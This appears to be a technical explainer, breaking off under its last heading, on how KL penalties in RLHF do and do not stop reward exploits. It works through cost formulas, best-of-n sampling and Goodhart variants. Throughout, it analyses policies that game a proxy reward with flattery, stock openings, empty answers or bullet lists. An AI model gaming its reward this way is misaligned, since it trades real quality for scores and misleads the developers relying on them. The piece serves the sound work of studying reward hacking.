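# Reward exploits reachable within a small KL divergence of the reference policy

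## The KL penalty in training against a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model towards qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as helpfulness or good style. Developers collect human judgments of the model's responses, train a second model to predict those judgments, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score well. The score only approximates what people want, so a bad response can still score highly. For example, it may open with a stock phrase that happens to raise the score, contain no real answer, or break everything into bullet points. Such a response, or a class of them, is an *exploit*.

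To guard against reward exploits, developers usually keep a frozen copy of the language model from before training against the reward model, and subtract reward in proportion to the trained model's Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from that copy. This divergence can be small even when the trained model produces exploits in most of its responses, provided that the copy already produced them occasionally.

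A *policy* is a language model treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The *reference policy*, written π0, is a frozen copy of the model, usually taken after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The *proxy reward* is the score that training maximises, and the *true reward* is the quality that the designers want.

### From comparisons to a score

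The standard recipe, as Lambert (2026) describes it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, starts from pairs. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The reward model is itself a language model, with a small extra layer that turns its reading of a prompt and response into a single number r. Its training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, which sets the probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 at

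P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r1 − r2)).

If two responses have equal scores, the reward model predicts that people will be evenly split between them. If one leads by one point, the model predicts that 73% of people will prefer it, and a two-point lead raises this to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to fit these predictions to the recorded choices as closely as possible. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score would not change them, and a reward of 3 means nothing by itself.

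Reward models match preferences only roughly. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar et al., 2023) puts the usual agreement between human annotators at 60 to 75%. The paper's own reward models, with a larger reward model standing in for human raters, were 60 to 75% accurate on comparisons outside the training set. Both responses in every pair came from the fine-tuned language model, which is common practice. A reward model trained this way learns from many responses typical of the reference policy and few of any other kind.

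A reinforcement-learning algorithm samples responses from the policy, scores them with the fixed reward model, and adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Two common algorithms in the literature are proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes many small updates, and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and compares each one's score with the group average.

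Newer training often replaces the reward model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) describes two substitutes. Where a task has a checkable answer, as in much of mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with the known one. Where a right answer can take many forms, or the task is a proof, developers use the verdict of another language model, an *AI judge*, as the reward. They prompt the judge with the question, the grading criteria and, if they have it, the correct answer. In one of the paper's experiments, a model with 0.5 billion parameters trained on grade-school word problems under a judge with 1.5 billion parameters that had the correct answer in its prompt. Having the answer leaves the judge less room for error, but its verdict is still a proxy reward because it can misjudge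 whether the response matches that answer.

### What the divergence measures

The KL divergence of a policy π from the reference policy, for a prompt x, is

KL(π‖π0) = E[ ln( π(y|x) / π0(y|x) ) ], with y drawn from π.

In words: take the responses that the trained policy produces, ask of each how much likelier it is under that policy than under the reference, and average the logarithm of the answer. The unit is the *nat*, and one nat corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. Training then maximises

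E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π0),

where R is the proxy reward and β, the *penalty coefficient*, is the amount of reward that each nat costs. At β = 0.1, five nats cost half a point.

Suppose the reference policy answers a prompt with a plain paragraph 90% of the time and a bulleted list 10% of the time. A trained policy that does each half the time has a divergence of 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1), or 0.51 nats. One that always writes the list has a divergence of ln(1/0.1), or 2.3 nats. Both numbers are small, but a reader would find the second policy's habits completely changed. If the reference policy never wrote the list, the ratio would have a zero denominator, and the divergence would be infinite even if the trained policy wrote the list only once in a thousand responses. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) states that the divergence is finite only if the policy gives zero probability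 to everything that has zero probability under the reference. Real language models give every token (a word or piece of a word) some probability, so theorists commonly assume, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does, that the reference can produce any text. Under that assumption, a policy that always gives an outlandish response has a large but finite divergence.

The KL penalty is large when a policy shifts to a rare response but small when it drops one, so it does little to preserve variety. A policy that always writes the paragraph and never the list has a KL divergence of only ln(1/0.9), about 0.1 nats, from the reference policy.

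The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the divergence of a whole response is, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes it, the expected sum of its tokens' log-ratios. A policy that differs from the reference by 0.02 nats per token differs by 10 nats over a 500-token response, and a typical response sampled from it is about 22,000 times more likely under it than under the reference. The sum doesn't depend on where in the response the change occurs. If a policy always begins with a phrase that the reference uses a tenth of the time, then continues as the reference would, its divergence is 2.3 nats, all from the opening. Averaged over 500 tokens, that is 0.005 nats per token.

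Some training code reports the average KL per token instead of the sum over the response. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which trains a model for work on catalysts, divides the summed log-ratios by the length of the response, whereas the example code in Lambert's book only sums them. A logged KL of 0.02 may therefore mean 10 nats over a 500-token response, and readers need to know which convention each paper follows before comparing their figures. GRPO, as *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes it, averages both the reward term and the penalty over tokens, so within one response the averaging doesn't change the weight of a nat of KL relative to the reward.

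GRPO also differs from the objective above in that its penalty for each token counts only that token's own divergence, not the divergence of the text that follows. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) argues that the correct training signal includes this later divergence. Without it, the penalty is too small for an early token that leads the response into text the reference policy would be unlikely to produce.

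### Penalty, cap and target

A fixed coefficient is one of three ways to hold a policy near its reference. The second is a *cap*, where training maximises the reward subject to KL ≤ K. The third is a *target*, where the code raises the coefficient β during training when the measured divergence is above the target and lowers it when the divergence is below.

All three lead to the same family of policies if training finds the true optimum. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the solution as a tilt of the reference policy towards high reward. The tilt multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(R/β), then rescales the results to add up to one. Under a cap, β is whatever value brings the divergence to K.

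A penalty and a cap behave differently when the reward contains a large error. A penalty subtracts a fixed amount of reward per nat of divergence but doesn't limit the total. At β = 0.1, an exploit that brings two extra points of reward can offset the penalty on up to 20 nats, and one that brings four points can offset it on up to 40. A cap of 10 nats stays at 10 in both cases, but it usually applies to the average over prompts, so a policy can diverge by far more than 10 nats on some prompts and very little on others. The *KL limit* is the divergence, in nats per response, that a cap allows or that a policy reaches under a penalty.

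The effect of the KL coefficient β depends on the scale of the reward. If every reward doubles, the same β restrains the policy half as much. GRPO often divides the rewards within each group by their standard deviation, so a β of 0.04 there restrains the policy differently than it would with a reward model's raw scores.

The choice of reference policy also matters. The GRPO baseline in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), a comparison of training algorithms on models that start from scratch, penalises distance from the snapshot that produced the latest batch of responses. This slows each step but doesn't limit how far the policy can move over the whole of training. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* shows that, in the idealised case, m rounds of optimisation, each penalised against the outcome of the round before, give the same policy as a single round against the original reference with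 the coefficient divided by m, so ten rounds with a β of 0.1 are equivalent to one round with a β of 0.01.

### Best-of-n as a yardstick

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model involves no training of the policy. *Best-of-n* draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Coste and colleagues give its divergence from the reference as

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

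The formula can be derived by ranking every response that the reference could give on a scale u from 0, the lowest score, to 1, the highest. At rank u, the winner of n draws has n·u^(n−1) times the density of a single draw. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over winners gives the formula, as long as no two responses tie. The result doesn't depend on the reward model, so for a given n, a good reward model and a worthless one produce the same KL divergence.

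The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the reference policy is 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Coste and colleagues went up to n = 12,500, about 8.4 nats, which took roughly 700 hours of GPU time for 1,000 prompts. Each further nat multiplies the number of draws by about 2.7, so best-of-n never gets very far from the reference.

Best-of-n would need about 60,000 draws per prompt to reach the 10 nats of the 500-token example. Reinforcement learning goes much further. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, most PPO runs stayed below 150 nats, a range that extends far beyond any best-of-n run. They estimated the divergence differently for the two methods, so the scales do not match exactly. Lambert also notes that PPO uses much more KL than best-of-n.

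### Why developers use the penalty, and who still does

For exploits, the KL penalty's relevant purpose is to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. As Ackermann and colleagues describe it, people train or design a proxy reward on samples from an initial policy, so the proxy should remain accurate for policies close to that one. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the danger as collapse, in which training converges on a few high-scoring responses that exploit the reward model's errors. *CatalyticMLLM* lists "exploitative outputs" among the things its penalty should prevent, along with degraded language and drifting format.

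Others use the penalty to keep training stable and preserve a model's general abilities. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* credits it with both benefits, and some of the best direct evidence concerns them. *APO* (2025) trained models that handle both images and text, with and without the penalty. The models trained without it did better at most training steps on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, but those trained with it did consistently better on general benchmarks. In *Target Policy Optimization*, GRPO without a penalty collapsed when the reward was sparse and came only at the end of a task, and its error rose as training went on. These are good reasons to keep a penalty to limit forgetting and instability, but neither experiment tests whether staying close to the reference keeps a reward model accurate.

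Recipes published in 2025 and 2026 tend to keep the KL penalty for learned reward models and drop it for rule-based rewards. Lambert writes that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 penalise the KL divergence from a reference policy. He adds that removing the penalty is common for reasoning models, which train for longer and on rewards less prone to *over-optimisation*, the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. *Magistral* (2025), the report on a family of reasoning models from the French company Mistral, found that the policy moved far from the reference with or without the penalty, and that the penalty did not justify keeping a second model in memory to compute it. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, also omits the penalty, as *BFS-PO* (2026) notes. Ackermann and colleagues write that GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, two families of open-weight models, also dropped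 it for rule-based rewards.

Other methods keep the KL penalty. *iGRPO* (2026), which trains mathematical reasoning, includes a per-token penalty, and *Target Policy Optimization* uses one with a coefficient of 0.001 on grade-school problems. DeepSeek-AI found that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths, and that in mathematics a weak penalty, or none, can give better results. The case for omitting the penalty is much weaker for the general tasks in the same training run, where a language model grades each response against a rubric written for the prompt.

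It is harder to establish how many developers have switched the penalty off. Lambert presents his list as known examples and warns that a report may leave out a technique its authors used. The trend toward dropping the penalty is clear enough for rewards that a program can check. Ackermann and colleagues consider dropping it risky when the reward comes from a reward model or an AI judge, since either can be wrong in ways that a policy learns to exploit.

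## How much KL it costs to make an exploit common

If a trained policy gives an exploit often and the reference policy gives it rarely, the two policies must differ by at least a certain number of nats. That minimum depends on only two numbers: the exploit's *reference probability* p, which is how often the reference policy produces it on a given prompt, and its frequency q under the trained policy. The least divergence that takes the exploit from p to q is

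q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This is the *KL cost* of the exploit. The probabilities, rewards and coefficients below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic, except where a named paper measured them. Whether a real exploit is within reach depends on its measured probability under a particular reference policy.

### Why this is the minimum

Sort every possible response into two groups, the exploit and everything else. The trained policy's probability for any exploit response is q times that response's share of the exploit group, and the reference policy's probability is p times its own share. The logarithm of the ratio therefore splits into ln(q/p) plus the logarithm of the ratio of shares. The other group splits in the same way, and averaging over the trained policy's responses gives

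KL(π‖π0) = q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) + q · KL(exploit group) + (1 − q) · KL(other group).

The last two terms measure how much the trained policy has changed the mix of responses inside each group. A KL divergence is never negative, so the minimum total is the sum of the first two terms.

To raise an exploit's probability from p to q with the least KL, a policy keeps the relative probabilities among exploit responses unchanged, and likewise among all other responses. It multiplies the probability of every exploit response by q/p and the probability of every other response by (1 − q)/(1 − p). For example, to raise an exploit's rate from 1 in 1,000 to one half, it makes each exploit response 500 times as likely and each other response about half as likely.

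Under the data-processing inequality, replacing each response with a coarser description, such as a yes-or-no label for "exploit", can reduce the divergence between two policies but never increase it. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) uses the same inequality to bound the divergence of best-of-n.

A neural network may not reach the minimum, because all its responses depend on the same parameters and a training step that makes one response more likely also changes the probabilities of others. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out that some changes to a policy add divergence without affecting either the proxy or the true reward, while very small, well-targeted changes could alter its behaviour substantially. The formula gives the divergence of the best-targeted change. If the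 measured divergence is below that value, the policy can't be using the exploit at that frequency, but a higher divergence doesn't show that it uses the exploit.

### The price list

The table gives the cost in nats for four reference probabilities and four frequencies.

| Reference probability | Used 10% of the time | Used 50% of the time | Used 90% of the time | Always used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
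| 1 in 100 | 0.14 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.37 | 2.8 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.60 | 3.9 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.1 | 6.2 | 12.1 | 13.8 |

When the policy always uses the exploit, the formula reduces to ln(1/p). If the exploit is ten times rarer under the reference policy, always using it therefore takes only 2.3 more nats. The 10 nats in the previous section's 500-token example are enough to use a 1-in-10,000 exploit every time, and 15 nats, a modest amount for reinforcement learning, are enough for a one-in-a-million exploit.

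Using an exploit only occasionally adds even less KL divergence. When q is small but much larger than p, the divergence is roughly q · ln(q/p). *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applies this approximation to a token string found by an automated search for high scores under Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. The string's log-probability under the chat model Llama 2-chat was about −1,340. A policy that matched Llama 2-chat 99% of the time and produced this string the other 1% would diverge from it by 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. Constant use of a one-in-a-million exploit requires only slightly more divergence, about 13.8 nats. Always producing the string would require 1,340 nats, which any ordinary KL limit would prevent.

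The KL divergence needed to make an exploit common depends on the reference policy's total probability of producing any response that earns the unearned reward. If a hundred different phrases all fool a reward model and each has a reference probability of one in a million, their combined probability is about 1 in 10,000. Always using one of them takes 9.2 nats, compared with 13.8 nats for always using one particular phrase. Probability also adds up across positions. If a phrase raises the score wherever it occurs, and the reference policy would write it with probability 1 in 100,000 at each of 500 positions, it appears in about 0.5% of responses. Always including it takes 5.3 nats, compared with 11.5 nats if it worked in only one position. An estimate based on a single wording in a single position can therefore greatly overstate the KL divergence needed.

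### What a KL limit allows

A developer usually knows the KL limit and wants to know how common an exploit could become under it. To find out, expand the cost formula as

q · ln(1/p) + (1 − q) · ln(1/(1 − p)) − h(q),

where h(q) = −q · ln q − (1 − q) · ln(1 − q) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability q. The middle term is never negative, and h(q) is never more than ln 2, about 0.69, its value at q = 1/2. If the policy spends at most D nats, it follows that

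q ≤ (D + ln 2) / ln(1/p).

With D = 5 and p = 1 in 1,000,000, the right-hand side is 5.69/13.82, so a limit of 5 nats still allows the exploit in up to about 41% of responses. The bound rises to 82% for a 1-in-1,000 exploit. For a 1-in-100 exploit it exceeds 100%, so the limit has no effect.

The bound is accurate for middling exploit frequencies and loose for small ones. If the exploit has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference policy, the bound and the exact solution of the cost formula both give 41% at 5 nats. At 0.1 nats, the bound gives 5.7% but the exact solution is 1.2%. For very tight KL limits, it is better to solve the formula numerically.

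Developers usually limit the average divergence over many prompts. If the exploit is equally rare on every prompt, the bound still holds for its average frequency, because using it unevenly across prompts requires more divergence than using it evenly. A policy that uses a one-in-a-million exploit in a fifth of its responses to every prompt has a divergence of about 2.3 nats, whereas one that always uses it on a fifth of the prompts and never on the rest has an average divergence of about 2.8 nats.

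But exploits are usually more common on some prompts than others, so a policy can have a small average divergence even if it always exploits some prompts. Suppose the reference policy gives an empty answer 1% of the time on one prompt in five, and almost never on the rest. A policy that always gives the empty answer on that fifth of the prompts, and otherwise behaves like the reference, has an average divergence of 0.92 nats, which is within a limit of one nat.

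### The switch under a penalty

With a penalty, the developer sets β, and the amount of divergence follows from the rewards on offer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, work out which policy is then best. For one prompt, training maximises

E[R] − β · E[ln(π/π0)],

with both averages over the trained policy's responses. Since R equals β · ln(e^(R/β)), the reward can move inside the logarithm, and the objective becomes

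−β · E[ln( π / (π0 · e^(R/β)) )].

Let Z be the sum of π0 · e^(R/β) over all responses, so that π* = π0 · e^(R/β) / Z is a proper probability distribution. The objective is then

β · ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on the trained policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when the trained policy equals π*. The best policy under the penalty is therefore π*, the tilted reference policy of the previous section.

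Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the prior and e^(R/β) as the evidence. On this view, an exploit has prior probability p, and a mistaken reward counts as evidence just as a correct one does.

The rescaling factor Z cancels when one compares two responses. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, states the result for any pair: the ratio of their probabilities under the best policy is the ratio under the reference, multiplied by e raised to the reward difference over β. Now suppose that every exploit response scores Δ points above every other response, and that the others all score the same. Adding up each group gives

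q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) · e^(Δ/β).

The exploit makes up half of all responses when Δ/β equals ln((1 − p)/p), which is almost exactly ln(1/p) for a rare exploit. Comparing the reward gain with the KL penalty gives the same threshold, because a policy that always uses the exploit gains Δ in reward and incurs a penalty of β · ln(1/p).

If an exploit has a reference probability p of 1 in 10,000, ln(1/p) is 9.2. The table shows the best policy at three values of β when the exploit's advantage is one point.

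| β | Δ/β | Frequency of the exploit | Divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 1.5% | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 69% | 5.7 |
| 0.05 | 20 | nearly 100% | 9.2 |

The exploit's frequency rises from 10% to 90% as β falls from 0.143 to 0.088, so a developer who lowers β in steps could see almost no exploitation at one setting and find it in most responses at the next. For a one-point advantage, the exploit appears in half of responses at a β of about 0.22 if it starts at 1 in 100, 0.14 at 1 in 1,000, 0.11 at 1 in 10,000 and 0.07 at one in a million. These thresholds are proportional to Δ, so preventing an exploit worth three points from becoming common requires a β three times as large.

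As the previous section noted, running several rounds, with each round's KL penalty measured from the previous round's policy, has the same effect as one round with a lower β. In the example, with β = 0.2, the exploit appears in 1.5% of responses after one round, 69% after two, and nearly all by the fourth. No round moves the policy more than 2.3 nats from the previous round's policy.

An experiment by Ackermann and colleagues only partly matches what one might expect from this equivalence. The proxy reward after resets was roughly in the range that single-stage training reached, as the derivation implies, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. This surprised them, and they attribute it to the path that training takes. The formula for the best policy describes where training would end if it ran to completion, and two runs with similar proxy rewards can produce different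 shares of good and bad responses.

Under a KL cap, β adjusts to the rewards, so in the two-group case the best policy uses the exploit as often as the cap permits, whether the exploit's reward advantage Δ is 0.1 or 10 points.

Real honest responses vary in score, which makes the exploit's rise less abrupt because lowering β also shifts probability toward the better-scoring honest responses. If honest rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 and the 1-in-10,000 exploit scores one point above their mean, the exploit reaches 23% at β = 0.1, compared with 69% when honest responses all score the same. At β = 0.05 it reaches 94%. An exploit needs a larger advantage to become equally common when the reward model separates good honest answers more widely from ordinary ones.

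### Honest improvements pay the same price

The derivation does not depend on the true reward, so it applies equally to a correct solution that the reference policy finds once in 10,000 attempts and that scores one point above the usual answer. At β = 0.2, the best policy gives this solution 1.5% of the time, the same rate as for the exploit. A developer who chooses that β to keep the exploit rare therefore keeps the correct solution rare as well.

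*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) generalizes this to training against a *verifier*, a program that accepts or rejects each response. A limit on KL bounds the probability of an accepted wrong answer only relative to its probability under the reference, so it is sure to be small only when the limit and the reference probability are both small. The penalty also depends only on the policy and its reference, so swapping which accepted answers are right and which are wrong, with the verifier fixed, would not change training. Therefore, no setting of β can guarantee fewer wrong answers without also reducing the right ones, unless the developer knows more about which answers are correct.

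The penalty can still separate honest improvements from exploits when the improvements are more common in the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives a better answer with probability 1 in 100 and an exploit with probability 1 in 1,000,000, and both score one point above everything else. At β = 0.1, the best policy gives the better answer 99.5% of the time and the exploit 0.01% of the time. A KL penalty works as intended here because the reference policy is already fairly good and rarely produces the exploit.

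A weak reference policy makes β harder to choose. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that staying close to such a reference limits the trained policy's performance, while lowering β lets the policy exploit errors in the proxy reward.

The better answer and the exploit in the last example keep their 10,000-to-1 ratio from the reference policy. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) emphasise in *Wrong the Same Way* that equal rewards always preserve such ratios. If a verifier gives the same reward to right answers and to some wrong ones, the best policy under the penalty gives all of these answers more often but in the same proportions, whatever the value of β. On each prompt, the share of wrong answers among the accepted ones is therefore the same as in the reference policy.

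Li and colleagues tested the penalty on a task small enough to compute every probability exactly. They trained a two-layer transformer on 64 single-digit multiplication problems with a verifier that accepted the right product and one chosen wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of the model's accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, training reduced that share by about ten percentage points and reached 97.8% accuracy. With β at 0.3, the share did not change and accuracy was 82.1%.

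The penalty did harm here because ordinary training happened to correct the error. When the verifier rejected a wrong answer on one problem, that answer became less likely on the others too, because all the problems used the same parameters. When the verifier accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, training at a higher learning rate raised the share of wrong answers by 60 percentage points, and staying at the reference proportions would have been much better. The experiment used two-digit answers and planted errors, so it is far from a chat model, but it shows that a KL penalty can preserve errors that training would otherwise remove.

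### Best-of-n and the chance of meeting an exploit

Best-of-n can select an exploit only if one of the n draws contains it. For an exploit that outscores every other response, the frequency under best-of-n is the chance that it appears at least once:

1 − (1 − p)^n.

The table's columns correspond to about 1.8, 5.9 and 10 nats of KL by the formula in the previous section. Gao and colleagues used n as large as 60,000 in one experiment.

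| Reference probability | n = 16 | n = 1,000 | n = 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 9.5% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.002% | 0.1% | 5.8% |

Under best-of-n sampling, an exploit becomes common once n is around 1/p. Under a KL penalty, it becomes common once e^(Δ/β) is around 1/p, so e^(Δ/β) corresponds to n. Best-of-n compares only ranks, so an exploit that beats the best honest candidate by a hundredth of a point is selected as surely as one that beats it by ten points. Under a penalty, an advantage of a hundredth of a point barely raises the exploit's probability unless β is tiny.

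Best-of-n uses more KL than necessary to make an exploit common. Best-of-1,000 has a divergence of 5.9 nats and produces a 1-in-1,000 exploit in 63% of responses. According to the formula for the required KL, 3.7 nats is enough to reach 63%, and 5.9 nats is enough to reach 90%. The other 2.2 nats come from selection within the exploiting and honest responses, mostly from choosing high-scoring honest responses when no exploit turns up. Reinforcement learning can in principle use all 5.9 nats to make the exploit more common.

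The outcome changes when some honest responses score higher than the exploit. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show that best-of-n returns a given response with probability F^n − G^n, where F is the chance that a single draw from the reference scores no higher than that response and G is the chance that it scores lower. If an exploit appears once in 1,000 draws and one draw in 100 is an honest response that outscores it, best-of-16 returns the exploit 1.4% of the time and best-of-100 returns it 3.5% of the time. Best-of-1,000 almost never returns it, because the candidates are nearly certain to include one of the better honest responses. More draws can therefore eliminate one exploit and bring in a rarer one with a higher score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which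 pushing such selection too far is bound to reduce true quality, and proposes a way to choose the sampling parameters accordingly.

Beirami and colleagues also prove that the usual formula for the divergence of best-of-n, ln n − (n − 1)/n, is only an upper bound, which matters for exploits. The formula is nearly exact when every individual response is very unlikely, as with long texts, but it can be far too high when the reference is likely to produce the same response several times in n draws. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs and the reward favours one. The true divergence never exceeds ln 2, however large n becomes, while the formula grows without limit.

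A short exploit, such as an empty answer, falls into this second case. If the highest-scoring response is a single string with a reference probability of 1 in 1,000, best-of-12,500 returns it almost every time. The true divergence is then 6.9 nats, the same as for a policy that always returns that string, but the formula gives 8.4. Increasing n further raises the formula's value, although the policy has stopped changing.

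### Paid once, or paid at every token

The KL penalty adds up over the tokens of a response. The reward model usually scores the response once, at its end, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The penalty for an exploit therefore depends on how many of its tokens are unlikely under the reference policy.

A stock opening phrase adds KL only at the start of a response. Suppose the phrase is four tokens long, and the reference policy begins a response with the first token once in 1,000 times, then picks each of the other three with probability one half. The whole phrase has a reference probability of 1 in 8,000, so always using it adds 9.0 nats of KL. As with the opening phrase in the previous section, the later tokens add nothing if the policy continues as the reference would, so the total is 9.0 nats whether the response is 50 tokens long or 2,000.

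Changing word choice throughout a response adds much more KL than adding a stock opening. Suppose that one token in ten is a choice between a plain word and a grander synonym, and that the reference picks the synonym 20% of the time, whatever it has written before. A policy that picks it 80% of the time adds 0.83 nats of KL at each choice. That comes to 42 nats over a 500-token response, which has 50 such choices, and 83 nats over 1,000 tokens. At β = 0.1, the synonyms in the 500-token response must raise the reward by 4.2 points to offset the KL penalty, while the stock opening must raise it by only 0.9.

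The KL penalty can favour exploits over honest responses. Opening with flattery is a small local change, whereas checking each step of a long argument may alter many tokens. If both raise the proxy reward by two points, the penalty can outweigh the gain from checking but not the gain from flattery.

A style that runs through the whole response can also require little KL if the reference policy sometimes writes that way already. The synonyms required so much because the reference made each choice independently, so a response full of them was extremely rare. Real models tend to continue in the style they started with. If 1 in 100 responses from the reference is ornate from beginning to end, always answering in that style requires 4.6 nats, however long the responses are. Bulleted lists are similar. After the first bullet the reference is likely to write a second, so when a policy always starts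 a list, the KL comes mainly from the first bullet.

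## Why a limit on distance catches extrapolation but not selected errors

Developers who rely on a KL limit to prevent exploits assume that a reward model makes its worst mistakes on responses unlike its training data. Some exploits do come from such mistakes, but others come from mistakes about ordinary responses, or about responses too rare to appear in the labels yet common enough for a policy to adopt within its limit. Work on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once people optimise for it, helps distinguish these cases.

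### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its link to the goal.

In the *regressional* variant, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. Gao and colleagues calculate the loss when true reward and noise are independent and normally distributed. If the two have equal variance, a response that scores two points above average is, on average, only one point better. Half the apparent gain is noise, but a higher score still predicts a better response. Under these assumptions, this variant alone can't make the true reward fall as the proxy rises. Gao and colleagues did see it fall, so they conclude that either the noise has some other distribution or another variant contributes.

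In the *extremal* variant, selection moves into a region where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. The proxy may rest on a simplification that was accurate enough in the original region, or the relationship itself may change. For example, an instrument gives readings that are too low when the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. The KL penalty rests on the intuition that typical outputs avoid the extremal problem and that optimising too hard leads away from them.

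In the *causal* variant, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but changing the proxy doesn't affect the goal. A teacher who changes students' grades raises the measure of learning without teaching anything.

In the *adversarial* variant, an agent whose goals differ from those of the person using the proxy causes the collapse. Manheim and Garrabrant's examples include a story from colonial India, possibly a legend, in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

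### Extrapolation error and selected error

*Extrapolation error* is a reward model's error on responses unlike its training data, and it corresponds to extremal Goodhart. *Selected error* is error that a policy comes to produce because it raises the policy's score. Its closest match is adversarial Goodhart, although people dispute whether the match is exact.

The same mistake can be both an extrapolation error and a selected error, because the first term describes where the error lies and the second describes why the policy produces it. Suppose a reward model trained only on English overrates Welsh, which is an extrapolation error. If training then moves the policy towards Welsh because Welsh scores well, it is also a selected error. A KL limit can prevent this error if the reference policy almost never writes Welsh. The limit is much less useful against selected errors on responses that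 the reference policy already gives occasionally.

### The argument, step by step

1. The reward model learns from responses sampled from the reference policy, so a limit on KL from the reference stands in for a limit on distance from the reward model's training data.
2. Extrapolation error grows with distance from those data, so the limit reduces it.
3. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely, so the policy adopts exploits for the size of their errors, wherever they lie.
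4. Some large errors lie close to the reference, because raters have biases that the reward model learns, and because a sample of N responses often contains no case of an event rarer than 1 in N.
5. A policy that can spend D nats can make universal any behaviour that the reference produces with probability e^−D or more.
6. The limit therefore leaves these errors within reach.

The fifth step follows from the formula for KL divergence, which shows that always using an exploit takes ln(1/p) nats. The other steps are claims about reward models, labels and training, and they are open to doubt, some more than others.

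### How far the labels reach

Suppose raters label N responses drawn independently from the reference policy. The chance that a behaviour with probability p appears in none of them is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−pN). This is 37% at p = 1/N, 5% at p = 3/N, and 90% at p = 1/(10N). A policy that always uses a 1-in-100,000 behaviour is about 11.5 nats from the reference policy, and one that uses it in half its responses is 5.1 nats away. With 100,000 labelled responses, a policy more than about 11.5 nats away can therefore always use a behaviour that the raters probably never saw. Each further nat multiplies the number of labelled responses needed to cover such behaviours by about 2.7. Covering 15 nats takes 3.3 million responses, and covering the 150 nats that some of the PPO runs of Coste and colleagues approached would take about 10^65.

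Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 comparisons and held out a tenth of them for testing. The remaining 90,000 training pairs contain 180,000 responses, or 12.1 nats of coverage by this count.

A reward model is unlikely to learn much from a single case among 100,000, so this count is generous. If the model needs a hundred examples of a behaviour to score it correctly, 100,000 responses cover only behaviours with a probability of at least 1 in 1,000, and the gap starts at 6.9 nats.

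Raters are also less likely to see an exploit that works on only one kind of prompt. If requests for legal advice make up 1% of prompts, only 1,000 of the 100,000 labelled responses concern them. An exploit that the reference policy produces once in 1,000 legal answers has a 37% chance of not appearing in those responses. Always using it on legal prompts adds only 0.07 nats to the KL divergence averaged over all prompts.

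More labels don't correct errors that come from the raters. Suppose raters favour bulleted lists whatever they contain, and the reference writes a list in 10% of its responses. The labelled set then contains thousands of lists with inflated ratings, and more comparisons would teach the reward model the same bias more precisely. A policy that always writes a list, but otherwise matches the reference, has a KL divergence of 2.3 nats from it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out this kind of error, because a large reward model stands in for the human raters and its scores are treated as the truth. Their example of such an error is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

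### Does staying near the reference mean staying near the data?

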